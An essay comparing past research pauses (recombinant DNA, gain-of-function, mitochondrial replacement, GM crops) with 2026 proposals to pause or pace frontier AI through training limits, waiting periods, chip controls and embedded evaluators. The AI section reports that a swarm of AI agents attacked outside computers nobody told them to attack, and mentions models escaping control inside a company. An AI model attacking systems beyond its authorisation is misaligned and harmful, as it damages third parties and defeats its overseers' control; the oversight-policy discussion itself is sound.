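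The wider evidence on where companies put their research is thin. According to WIPO, a handful of European countries were at the forefront of modified crops in the early 1990s, before European patent filings began to fall behind. But American filings may have grown faster because American companies had a large home market, even if no European company moved its research. Smyth also reports that the EU's share of world investment in research on new active ingredients for pesticides fell from a third in the 1980s to 7.7 per cent in 2005–2014. Smyth blames strict rules for this decline too, but the rules on modified crops do not cover pesticides. Some of the decline in European crop research may therefore be part of a broader shift in the farm supply industry.

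### The grant to Wuhan

According to a common account, the 2014 funding pause pushed coronavirus research from American laboratories to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. People who give this account usually point to an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that paid the Wuhan institute to do part of the research.

The dates do not support the claim that the pause moved EcoHealth's work to Wuhan. EcoHealth's application reached the NIH on 5 June 2013 and already listed the Wuhan institute, according to a record released by the NIH (2023). NIH's *Notice of Award* (2014) is dated 27 May 2014 and provided $666,442 for the first year. The White House announced the pause on 17 October 2014, 16 months after the application and almost five months after the award.

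The pause might still have shifted particular experiments to Wuhan later. In Senate testimony, Richard Ebright (2024), a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, dated the institute's gain-of-function research on bat coronaviruses to 2015–2019, after the pause began. But the pause applied to federal money wherever scientists spent it, so moving an experiment to China would have avoided the rule only if private or foreign money paid for it. Showing that the pause moved the work would require identifying an experiment that an American laboratory gave up and the Wuhan institute then took over, not just a rise in research at Wuhan.

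A separate dispute is whether the pause's definition covered the Wuhan work. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024) sets out the correspondence. In May 2016 the NIH's infectious disease institute asked EcoHealth whether the pause covered its research. EcoHealth, which wanted to build hybrids of MERS-like viruses, replied that the hybrids were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. In July the institute concluded that the pause did not apply, but it required the scientists to stop work and report the result if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain.

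One experiment may have crossed that threshold. EcoHealth described it in a progress report due in September 2019, which the NIH did not receive until August 2021. EcoHealth said the data came from an experiment it had already reported. NIH experts thought the data more likely came from a different experiment and asked for the original laboratory notebooks, which the Wuhan institute never provided.

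Ebright argues that the work in Wuhan met the government's definition. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, also writes that the NIH kept funding gain-of-function research there despite the pause. The definition depends on what scientists could expect beforehand, so an unexpectedly fast-growing virus would breach the grant's condition without proving that the original decision was wrong. However, officials relied heavily on the applicant's own forecast, which was a weak way to decide. Neither side's position supports the claim that the pause moved research abroad. Either officials failed to apply the pause to work already planned for Wuhan, as the critics argue, or the pause did not cover that work, as the NIH maintained.

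Concerns about safeguards in Wuhan have more support. The grant required the institute to follow American biosafety guidance, but in July 2020 the NIH suspended it, citing reports of serious biosafety concerns there. The NIH concluded that the Wuhan research had probably violated the NIH's biosafety protocols. HHS later described this conclusion as "undisputed", though this was partly because the institute did not respond. EcoHealth's agreement with the institute also lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. In 2023 HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, and in 2024 it suspended EcoHealth.

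The NIH was therefore paying for research whose safety it could not properly check. The 2026 limits on foreign collaboration address this problem more directly than the 2014 pause did. None of this establishes how COVID-19 began, which remains unresolved, and the answer would not change whether the grant or the pause came first.

### Mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a small amount of DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, embryologists move the chromosomes from the mother's egg, which can be done before or after fertilization, into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and no chromosomes of its own. Nearly all of the child's DNA still comes from the two parents.

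Since December 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from accepting applications for trials involving embryos with heritable genetic changes. In *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, Johnson and Bowman (2022) explain that no American law specifically forbids mitochondrial replacement. The restriction on the FDA still works as a ban, because clinics need the agency's permission to offer the treatment and the agency may not consider giving it.

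John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to mitochondrial disease. Zhang's team worked on the eggs in New York, froze the resulting embryo and shipped it to an affiliated clinic in Guadalajara, Mexico, which transferred it to the mother. She had a healthy boy in April 2016, the first known birth from the treatment. One of the scientists reportedly said the team had gone to Mexico because there were no rules there.

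Here too, the congressional bar came too late to have caused the move abroad. According to BuzzFeed, Zhang performed the procedure in Mexico in the summer of 2015, months before Congress acted. The obstacle then was the FDA's ordinary requirement for permission, which Zhang was unlikely to get. *Mitochondrial DNA Modification in Assisted Reproduction* reports that in 2014 the FDA found too little animal evidence to justify human trials.

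Only the last step moved abroad, so neither country fully oversaw the clinic's work. An ethics board in Mexico approved the method, but no board in the United States reviewed the work on the eggs in New York. *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017) showed that Mexico had relevant rules, which prohibited some uses of the technique. But Johnson and Bowman report that those rules could not be applied to this case once it emerged that the team had done the egg work in New York. The FDA (2017) told Zhang that exporting the embryo had also broken American rules.

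Work done after the bar is a better example of offshoring. In April 2016 Zhang asked the FDA to discuss a trial, and the agency refused because of the bar. Zhang's team later formed a partnership with a clinic in Kyiv, Ukraine, which offered the treatment to foreign patients for about $15,000. The clinic's first baby was born in January 2017, almost two years before a national bioethics commission approved its trial. The American bar does not explain all of this work, because the Ukrainian doctors had started without Zhang. They were using the treatment for infertility, and by 2019 their own data showed no benefit for older women.

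A Spanish company, Embryotools, made a similar move within the European Union. Spain required a favorable report from a national commission and then approval from health authorities, so the company helped run a 25-participant trial in Athens instead. Greece had a licensing system, and its fertility regulator and a hospital ethics board approved the trial. Greece's national bioethics commission advised against such trials in 2017, after the regulator had approved this one.

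Britain legalized mitochondrial donation in 2015 for women at very high risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease. The regulator, the HFEA, has licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, and must approve each patient. It had approved 35 by July 2025 (HFEA, 2025). In *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025) reported eight births among the first 22 women whose eggs the clinic fertilized for the procedure. At most 16 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood was faulty.

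*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all eight children were healthy at birth and developing normally. One later had a heart rhythm disorder, which doctors controlled with drugs, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away without treatment. After the heart problem appeared, the clinic arranged a heart check for every child born this way. By contrast, Zhang's team reported on its first baby at seven months and has released little information since. The baby's parents declined further mitochondrial testing unless it would help their son.

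Britain had the closest supervision, but its program treats only women who live in the UK. Patients from the United States and other countries who wanted the treatment had to look to clinics with looser oversight. A strict rule in one country can therefore increase risk if well-regulated programs abroad are closed to foreigners.

### What made work mobile

Mitochondrial replacement moved easily because a small team with the right skills could do it in a fertility clinic that already had most of the equipment. The team could freeze and ship an embryo, and the patient could fly. Patients paid for the treatment, so the doctors did not depend on grants. Zhang told Gizmodo that it could cost as much as $100,000. However, a host country can later prohibit the work. In 2003 a team that included Zhang reported a pregnancy in China using a similar technique, and the Chinese health ministry responded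 by prohibiting the technique as a treatment for infertility.

Stem cell biologists also had skills they could use abroad, and they could ship their cell lines frozen. But moving would have meant giving up their jobs and often their laboratories, and some could find private or state money at home. Much of the growth in stem cell research abroad came from scientists who already lived there and had their own governments' support. Established competitors can take up restricted work without anyone emigrating, which is also the usual worry about Chinese AI developers.

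Companies tend to do research near their customers. BASF kept laboratories in both Ghent and Raleigh, but it moved its plant science headquarters to North America, where farmers were buying modified seed. A restriction on sales can therefore drive research abroad even if the research itself is unrestricted, provided that there is a large market elsewhere for much the same product.

Research on dangerous pathogens is harder to move, because it may need an expensive high-containment laboratory and trained staff. It may also depend on where the pathogen lives. The EcoHealth project included collecting samples from live bats in caves, which gave it a reason to have a Chinese partner regardless of American policy. The NIH could attach conditions to the partner's work because it helped fund it, but when the partner withheld its notebooks, the agency could do no more than end the funding.

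## Whether the delay produced safety knowledge

Restrictions delay some research even when none of it moves abroad. The usual defense of a delay is that it gives scientists time to find out how dangerous the work is. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, explained why this can be a good reason to wait. They studied irreversible choices, such as developing a wild valley. If better information may arrive later, a planner who simply compares expected costs and benefits will develop the valley too readily, because developing it gives up the chance to act on that information. Keeping that chance has value even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

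### The value of waiting

Suppose a technology yields 10 in each of two periods and has a 15 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100, no matter when a government adopts it. Adopting it now is worth 20 minus 15, or 5. If the government waits one period and learns whether the technology is safe, it will adopt only a safe one, so waiting is worth an 85 per cent chance of gaining 10, or 8.5. If it learns nothing by waiting, adopting in the second period would be worth 10 minus 15, or minus 5, so it does not adopt and gets 0.

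Waiting is therefore better than adopting now only if the chance of an answer exceeds 5 divided by 8.5, or about 59 per cent. If the study needed to find the answer costs 1, the chance has to exceed 71 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the size of the possible loss.

| Possible loss | Value of adopting now | Chance of an answer that would justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11 | None is high enough |
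| 100 | 5 | Above 59% |
| 120 | 2 | Above 24% |
| 140 | −1 | Any |

Two people can therefore expect to learn the same amount from a pause and still disagree about whether to have one, because one of them fears a much larger accident. The last row also shows how a temporary halt can become permanent. If the possible loss is 140 and no answer ever comes, the government never adopts the technology.

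The agricultural economist Justus Wesseler has applied this reasoning to modified crops, including in the study that weighed the EU's halt on sugar beet against one euro per household. He points out that a crop can also bring irreversible benefits, such as avoiding lasting damage from pesticides, and that these count against waiting. Models of this kind usually assume that information arrives by itself, as news of crop prices does. But knowledge of a hazard usually depends on somebody designing a test, paying for it and getting permission to run it. Officials then have to be willing to change the rule.

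### Recombinant DNA

The 1974 moratorium yielded little new evidence, although the biologists who called for it wanted the NIH to oversee experiments on the hazards as well as write guidelines. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) reports that Andrew Lewis, a virologist in one of the conference's working groups, wanted more data on the risks before any of the work went ahead. Participants chose to restart most work with precautions and urged scientists to test whether the bacteria and vectors could escape and spread.

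A longer halt might not have produced the data Lewis wanted. Fredrickson quotes Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, asking how anyone could "determine the reality" without experimenting and taking a minimum of risk.

Containment was a way around this problem. In the two-period example, suppose that contained work yields 4 in the first period, endangers nobody outside the laboratory and has a 50% chance of showing whether the technology is safe. Contained work is then worth at least 4 plus half of 8.5, or 8.25. A complete halt with the same chance of showing whether the technology is safe is worth only 4.25, less than adopting the technology at once.

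The rules on containment also gave scientists a reason to produce safety data. Most used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by an NIH official, the guidelines ranked versions of it from EK1, the ordinary strain with approved vectors, to EK2 and EK3, which scientists had weakened further. The weakened bacteria, for example, needed nutrients that are scarce in nature and were harmed by sunlight and bile acids. Anyone who wanted approval for such a strain had to send the NIH data on how well it survived.

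Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who led the work on the best-known weakened strain, had been one of the more cautious biologists. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that he now saw almost no danger to people in putting foreign DNA into K-12.

That June, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on K-12. They could draw on studies in which volunteers swallowed the strain and it died out in their guts within days. Ephraim Anderson, who had complained about the wording of the moratorium, ran one of these studies. Talbot reports that the experts agreed K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

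This was strong evidence against the fear of a laboratory epidemic. But Peterson notes that even scientists who agreed that K-12 could not colonize the gut worried that it might pass its foreign DNA to hardier bacteria before it died. Some attendees told the NIH afterwards that the meeting had not settled this question.

### The polyoma tests

The most direct test of the original worry used polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumors in rodents. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, of the NIH's infectious disease institute, led a group that inserted the virus's DNA into plasmids and into phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They grew the recombinants in weakened *E. coli*. Then they gave mice the bacteria, the phages or purified DNA by mouth or injection and checked their blood for antibodies that would reveal an infection. Mice catch polyoma very easily, so the test was sensitive.

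The group published its main results in 1979. Live bacteria carrying the recombinant plasmids did not infect the mice. Some phages and purified DNA containing two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end did infect mice when injected, but they were far less infectious than the virus itself. The tests showed that cloning made the virus much less dangerous under these conditions, but not that every recombinant was harmless.

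The rules slowed the tests of whether P4 laboratories were needed, because scientists had to wait for P4 laboratories, which were among the scarcest in the country, to run them. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that "worst case" experiments with animal tumor viruses were due to begin that summer in a sealed trailer on the NIH campus, one of two new P4 laboratories that were almost ready.

A European test took longer still. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) recount in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that advisers to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) planned a polyoma experiment in February 1976. It needed approval from British regulators and help from Porton Down, and the final results did not arrive until 1980. By then the team was measuring infection in cultured mouse cells. None of its recombinants was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were significantly less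 so.

Critics thought the NIH had designed its test to reassure. Grist reports that the historian Susan Wright found a transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH virologists discussed which bacteria to use. A hardy strain that readily infected animals would have been the most demanding test, but the group preferred a weakened one, partly because it worried about public controversy and restrictions on its own research. One participant said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology." According to Wright, even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumors.

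Using the weakened strain was scientifically reasonable, since the guidelines required it for the most worrying experiments and regulators needed to know whether it was safe. But a test of weakened bacteria is poor support for relaxing the rules on hardier ones. Grist also alleges that no major journal published the disturbing results, which is at least overstated, because *Science* published the group's tumor tests in hamsters in 1979. The critics argue more convincingly that one virus in one kind of bacterium cannot represent all recombinant DNA, and that officials and newspapers often presented the result as if it did.

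### How the evidence changed the guidelines

The polyoma tests do not seem to have been the main reason the NIH first relaxed its guidelines, since it issued the revision in December 1978, before the group published. The NIH did not propose a formal risk-assessment program until April 1979, and it completed the plan that September. The Falmouth meeting had more influence, as did a January 1978 workshop at Ascot, England, where American and European virologists reviewed the cloning of viral DNA. They concluded that cloning the DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself and in most cases less risky. The NIH adopted their recommendations with a few changes.

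Evidence was only one of the pressures on the NIH. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO's advisers wanted looser rules from the beginning and saw risk experiments as a way to get them. The advisers had also approved an experiment with adenovirus DNA in a French P3 laboratory when American rules required P4. In December 1977, EMBO's executive secretary told an NIH hearing that Europeans were already doing studies that American scientists could not yet begin, which gave the NIH a reason to relax its rules regardless of the data.

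Even so, the review of evidence was real, and the revised guidelines made it easier to apply what was learned later. Anyone could now propose a change. The NIH published the proposal for comment, its advisory committee voted in an open meeting, and an official made the final decision. In Yanow's *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer* (1979), Singer called these procedures for constant revision an important difference from the original guidelines. Talbot reports that the NIH then changed the rules about every three months.

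According to Talbot, scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones by 1983 without demonstrating any actual hazard. Most of this reassurance came from doing the research under precautions, so a complete halt could not have provided it.

### European research on crop safety

The European Union spent far more on safety research than the NIH's early program did. It funded 81 projects on modified organisms between 1985 and 2000, for about €70 million, and another 50 between 2001 and 2010, for about €200 million. The projects covered questions such as whether genes spread to wild plants, whether insect-resistant crops harmed other insects, and whether modified food caused allergies. In 2010 the European Commission concluded from this work that modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants.

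Outdoor trials were reassuring too. Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) describes a Commission report which found that "nothing unusual has been observed" in field trials so far. The report attributed governments' reluctance to host more trials partly to fear that activists would destroy the crops and to unfinished rules on labelling and growing modified crops near conventional ones. It also suggested that Europe's research base in the field was probably weakening, which implies that a halt meant to allow time for research can drive researchers away.

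Long feeding trials came later, largely in response to a scare. In 2012 a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported more tumors in rats that ate NK603, a herbicide-tolerant maize. Each group had only ten rats of each sex, from a breed that often develops tumors anyway, so the result could easily have been due to chance. The journal retracted the paper in 2013.

The EU paid for two larger projects. GRACE, which received about €6 million, fed rats MON 810 maize in trials lasting 90 days and one year. G-TwYST, which received about €3 million, fed rats NK603 maize for two years, with 50 animals of each sex in the groups examined for cancer. Neither project found harm from the modified maize.

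GRACE, which the EU funded, also tested whether such trials were worth doing. In 2013 the EU had made a 90-day feeding study compulsory for most applications and had set a date to review the requirement in light of new research, including GRACE. The project concluded that routine feeding studies added little when chemical analysis had already shown that a modified crop was equivalent to a conventional one. The EU nevertheless kept the requirement.

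Reassuring findings did little to speed approvals because a lack of evidence was not the main cause of the delay. Governments tended to vote with domestic opinion, and no rule obliged them to approve a crop once the evidence reached a given standard. Many opponents also objected to patents, herbicide use or the power of seed companies, and feeding trials could not address these objections. Others distrusted studies that relied on companies' data, or thought no rat trial was long enough to rule out slow effects on people. More trials might persuade this last group, but no trial length was certain to satisfy them.

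### The British farm trials

Britain came closest to using a delay in the way that is optimal under Arrow and Fisher's model. From 1999, seed companies held back several herbicide-tolerant crops while government-funded scientists studied their effects on wildlife. For each crop, the scientists split about 60 to 70 fields in half, planted one half of each field with the modified crop and the other with a conventional one, and counted weeds, seeds and insects. The program cost around £6 million.

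The first results, published in October 2003, differed by crop. Field halves with modified beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds, fewer weed seeds and fewer of some insects than the conventional halves. Maize showed the opposite pattern. The scientists attributed the differences to the herbicides that farmers could use on each crop, not to the inserted genes. The maize result was less secure because most of the conventional fields had received atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw.

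In 2004 the government opposed growing the beet and the rape the way farmers had managed them in the trials, and accepted the maize with conditions. The delay had produced specific knowledge, some of it unfavorable to the crops, and ministers used it to decide on each crop separately. Farmers still got none of them, because Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, blaming the conditions.

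### The risk and benefit analysis of gain-of-function research

The NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific about $1.1 million for the risk and benefit analysis that accompanied the 2014 funding pause. A federal biosecurity advisory board was to use the results to recommend a policy. Gryphon released a draft in December 2015 and a final report of about 1,000 pages in 2016.

Scientists badly needed better estimates of the risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, estimated that a laboratory working for one year on a dangerous, transmissible flu virus had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu experiments, replied that the figure for laboratories like his was less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate is more than three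 million times as high as Fouchier's. Much of the gap came from different assumptions about how often workers in well-equipped laboratories infect themselves and how likely they would be to infect others.

Gryphon could not close that gap. It found that too little was known about human error in biological laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect someone, so it borrowed some error rates from other industries. It could compare one virus with another more reliably. Its models could estimate, for instance, how much more likely an escaped flu virus would be to start a pandemic if scientists had made it more transmissible. It described the benefits but did not quantify them.

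Relative risk helps identify which experiments need the most care, but it cannot determine whether an experiment is worth doing, because whether doubling a risk is acceptable can depend on how large the risk was to begin with. That decision requires an absolute risk and some measure of the benefit, and the analysis estimated neither with any confidence.

Accident data were missing partly because of how the government collected reports. The Congressional Research Service says laboratories must report some incidents to federal agencies, depending on the pathogen and the source of funding, but reports of other incidents never leave the institution where they happen. No single repository collects all the reports. Some researchers conclude that a risk-benefit assessment cannot reliably settle the dispute, since it also depends on guesses about the future and on how much risk people will tolerate.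 Others answer that experts in many fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data. Both are partly right, because an assessment based on incomplete data can rank experiments but cannot estimate the danger precisely.

The findings shaped the next rule. In May 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and the 2017 review system followed that approach. But the board reported 19 months into the 38-month pause, and officials spent the other half turning its advice into a procedure. The government had also paid for work that identified accident data as the most important gap in its knowledge, yet the gap was still largely unfilled nine years later. In March 2025 the Congressional Research Service described the data as incomplete and scattered.

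The analysis also probably did not need a pause, because Gryphon worked from published studies, interviews and models, and could have done so while the experiments continued. The pause did lower the risk of an accident while it lasted, which is a better argument for it. The government would probably have learned more about the danger by collecting accident reports from every high-containment laboratory than it did by stopping a few projects.

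### Moral limits on embryo research

The 14-day limit on embryo research and President Bush's funding limit both rest on moral judgments rather than predictions of harm, so no safety result could have satisfied either. An experiment can show whether a bacterium survives in the gut, but not whether it is acceptable for scientists to use a 15-day-old human embryo.

Biological facts still matter to a moral limit when the arguments for it depend on them, as the arguments from pain and twinning do. New findings about pain or twinning could move the limit by days or weeks for people who accept those arguments. They would not move it for someone who thinks an embryo has full moral status from conception.

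Since 1990, legislators have therefore learned more about public attitudes and laboratory technique than about safety. Opinion surveys and citizens' discussions are the nearest equivalent to the polyoma tests, because they test the limit's premise that the public would accept research up to this point and no further. A technical advance can also make a moral conflict less important without resolving it, as reprogrammed adult cells did for some stem cell research.

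It would be unfair to call a moral limit a failure because it produced no safety data, but its defenders also cannot justify it as a way to allow time for gathering such data. In the two-period example, the chance of an answer would be zero however long the government waited, so the case for the limit has to rest on the moral objection alone.

When a restriction rests on both moral and safety concerns, lawmakers can block safety research for moral reasons. Mitochondrial replacement raises a moral question about changing what children inherit and a medical question about whether they will be healthy. Britain had experts review the safety evidence four times between 2011 and 2016, before its regulator licensed the first clinic. In the United States, the bar on applications to the FDA prevents the trials that would show whether the treatment is safe.

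## Proposals to pause or slow frontier AI

Some people who build frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, now want limits on their own work, as Paul Berg and his colleagues did in 1974. A pause would halt a stage of AI development, while pacing would slow it or set conditions for the next step. As of early December 2026, the United States had enacted neither, and the main limits in force were ones companies had placed on themselves.

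### From the 2023 letter to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, but no leading laboratory stopped.

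Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted the option of a pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company asked the industry to agree on a way to slow down before it needed one. According to Scientific American, Anthropic thought a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed down. Anthropic gave few details beyond a comparison with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine.

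A month later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow the whole field together.

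Amodei's September essay asked for a slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The United States would also seek an agreement with China, as far as each side could verify it, while keeping its export controls.

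Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable." He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first two also count against slowing down, though less heavily. He is therefore judging that the United States can accept losing some of its lead but not all of it.

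### What the current proposals would bind

The sequel sets out five principles for a law. According to *AI*, a summary by the commentator Parekh (2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, submit to testing, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also face a waiting period and limits tied to their progress on safety. The table compares the waiting period, the limits, and the power to block a model with OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's voluntary measures.

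| Measure | How long | Trigger | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: Pachocki's common limits | Open-ended | A model reaches an agreed score | The companies jointly | A set advance in monitoring AI |
| Training: Anthropic's current delay | At least six weeks | None; a precaution | Anthropic | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security |
| Training and release: Amodei's proposed law | Open-ended | A model fails testing, or its abilities outrun its safeguards | Government or licensed testers, under legal thresholds | Better safeguards |
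| Building a successor: Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | A company trains a significantly more capable model | Legislators | The period expires |
| Building a successor: Anthropic's current wait | 14 days | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | The period expires |
| Release: Anthropic's current pause | Open-ended | Safeguards need time to catch up | Anthropic | Better detection of misuse |

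Amodei rejects a pause, but his company has temporarily halted training of its next model and general release of new models. These halts affect only that company. The proposed law could go further, because a block on training would stay in place if safeguards failed to improve, turning pacing into a pause.

### Limits on training

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed his common limits, which would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of unseen text. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.69 means the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems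 at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

A numerical limit has some of the appeal of the 14-day limit on embryo research, because a company can tell when it has reached it. Comparing companies is harder, because a model's loss per fragment depends on how many fragments it splits the text into. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 120 on the same passage, one that splits it into 150 fragments has a loss of 0.8 per fragment, while one that splits it into 200 has a loss of 0.6 and looks better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more fragments per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit.

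Measuring loss per character would remove that distortion, but the companies would still need a common test. Each now tests on its own private code. If a shared text were published, developers could train on it, so an outside body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a more serious objection on 4 December. Perplexity measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Pachocki's wording allows "other measurements" besides perplexity, so the limits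 could include a test of finished models.

Getting companies to agree on any such limit is difficult. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described three proposals to employees that the industry had already discussed.

Both companies say they have acted alone in the meantime. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost." Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (making it behave as intended). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a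 race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day.

### A wait before a model helps to build the next

The proposed waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with less and less human help. Under Anthropic's version, safety and security teams can use a new model immediately, but researchers working to make future models more capable have to wait 14 days. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, recommends 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it.

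A fixed wait takes up more of each development cycle as development speeds up. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days. A 14-day wait before its researchers can use each new model would keep them on the older one for about 12 per cent of the time, and a 60-day wait would do so for half of it. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the 14-day wait would take up almost half of it. With a 60-day wait, each model would be out of date before researchers could use it to build another.

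Waiting periods may still cause only a small total delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated their effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. During the wait, researchers in the model keep working with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The estimates depend on one forecasting model, but they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

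### Limits on release

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until Anthropic has better classifiers, programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. The pause reduces the danger from customers who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It does much less about a model that escapes control inside the company, where an unreleased model can still speed up research. This is why Amodei's proposed law would let testers block internal training as well as release.

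### Limits on chips

The AI researcher David Krueger argues for stopping AI development by controlling the supply of chips. Frontier training needs huge numbers of specialized chips, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Governments that controlled this supply could check compliance by tracking chips and inspecting data centers, without judging how capable a model was. But the same chips run existing AI services, so a strict limit would also affect uses that nobody wanted to stop. The limit would also need the cooperation of every country with an important part of the supply chain, and would become harder to enforce if developers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips.

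Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three chip-control bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Export controls are meant to slow China and preserve the American lead, which would make it safer for American companies to slow down. They differ from chip controls intended to halt AI development, which would stop American companies too.

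### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept to a 14-day wait, because they cannot see which model its researchers are using. Amodei's answer is to embed evaluators from an independent organization, such as the nonprofit METR, with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company was following its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

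Anthropic and OpenAI have already voluntarily agreed to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The evaluators can expose a broken promise but cannot stop a training run. Amodei's proposed law would make their access compulsory and let the government or licensed testers block a model.

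### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including any unintended hacking
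- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this and see that problems are fixed

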